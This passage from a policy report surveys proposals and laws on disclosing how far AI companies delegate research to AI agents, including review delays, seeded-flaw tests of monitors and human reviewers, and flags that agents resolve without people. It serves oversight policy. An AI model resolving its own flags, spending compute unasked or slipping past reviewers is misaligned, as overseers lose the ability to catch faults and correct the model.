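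The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a more selective approach, in which policymakers would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that work to safety research or to new applications of existing models. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under this arrangement. How much the approach would help oversight depends on where the thresholds are set. A rule based on a model's capability wouldn't necessarily slow the routine work on data and evaluations, where missed faults can accumulate.

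### What companies and governments have adopted

By late November 2026, companies had published only part of the information that Pistillo and colleagues want them to report.

| Proposed measure | What was public |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded flaws that monitors and people miss | Tests of automated monitors, but none of human reviewers |
| Time from an action to a flag, from the flag to review, and from review to a fix | Typical review times at Anthropic and a full timeline for one incident at OpenAI |
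| Automation level for each kind of task, and any line of research that agents lead throughout | Overall shares at Anthropic |
| Computing power that agents can spend unasked | No systematic reporting, according to Sarma and colleagues |
| Decisions reserved for people | No clear commitment about which ones |

The three delays show which step needs attention. In OpenAI's September incident, that was the last step, from review to stopping the run. Pistillo and colleagues also see a sudden increase in these delays as a warning to governments that reviewers can no longer cope. They want companies to separately report any flags that AI agents resolve on their own, because otherwise a company could shorten its delays by leaving people out.

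Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. This is the most important step so far, because comprehension audits and several proposed measures would need such access. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work. Giving evaluators access also isn't enough to let the public check a conclusion, as the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic showed.

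Both companies are also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check whether a company has management processes, not whether its staff understand what agents produce.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws "largely stop short" of requiring companies to disclose specific information about how much they delegate. They cite no law that makes a company disclose what share of its agents' work people review. California requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks or similar documents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to sharing safety reports with the EU's AI Office. These documents could include human review rates, but Pistillo and colleagues think policymakers would have to clarify that these duties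 to publish or share documents cover delegation.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how much overseers have to understand. US bank regulators have long expected banks to document and monitor the models they use, but their revised 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

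On 16 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre for AI standards to set up a task force on delegation, with companies reporting sensitive details in confidence. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests that companies name a supervisor for each system, as financial firms already do. The 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that naming supervisors would be enough to make them more careful.

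Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also thinks voluntary safety frameworks may have to become mandatory standards, possibly with outside auditors.

A law that required companies to disclose only the share of work people review could make oversight worse. A company that reads 2% of its agents' work and notices half of the faults there catches 1% of all faults. If it told the same reviewers to read twice as much in the same time and they noticed only a quarter of the faults, its published review rate would double but it would still catch 1%. A useful disclosure would also have to include the share of faults that reviewers notice in the work they read, which companies can't report until they have tested their reviewers.
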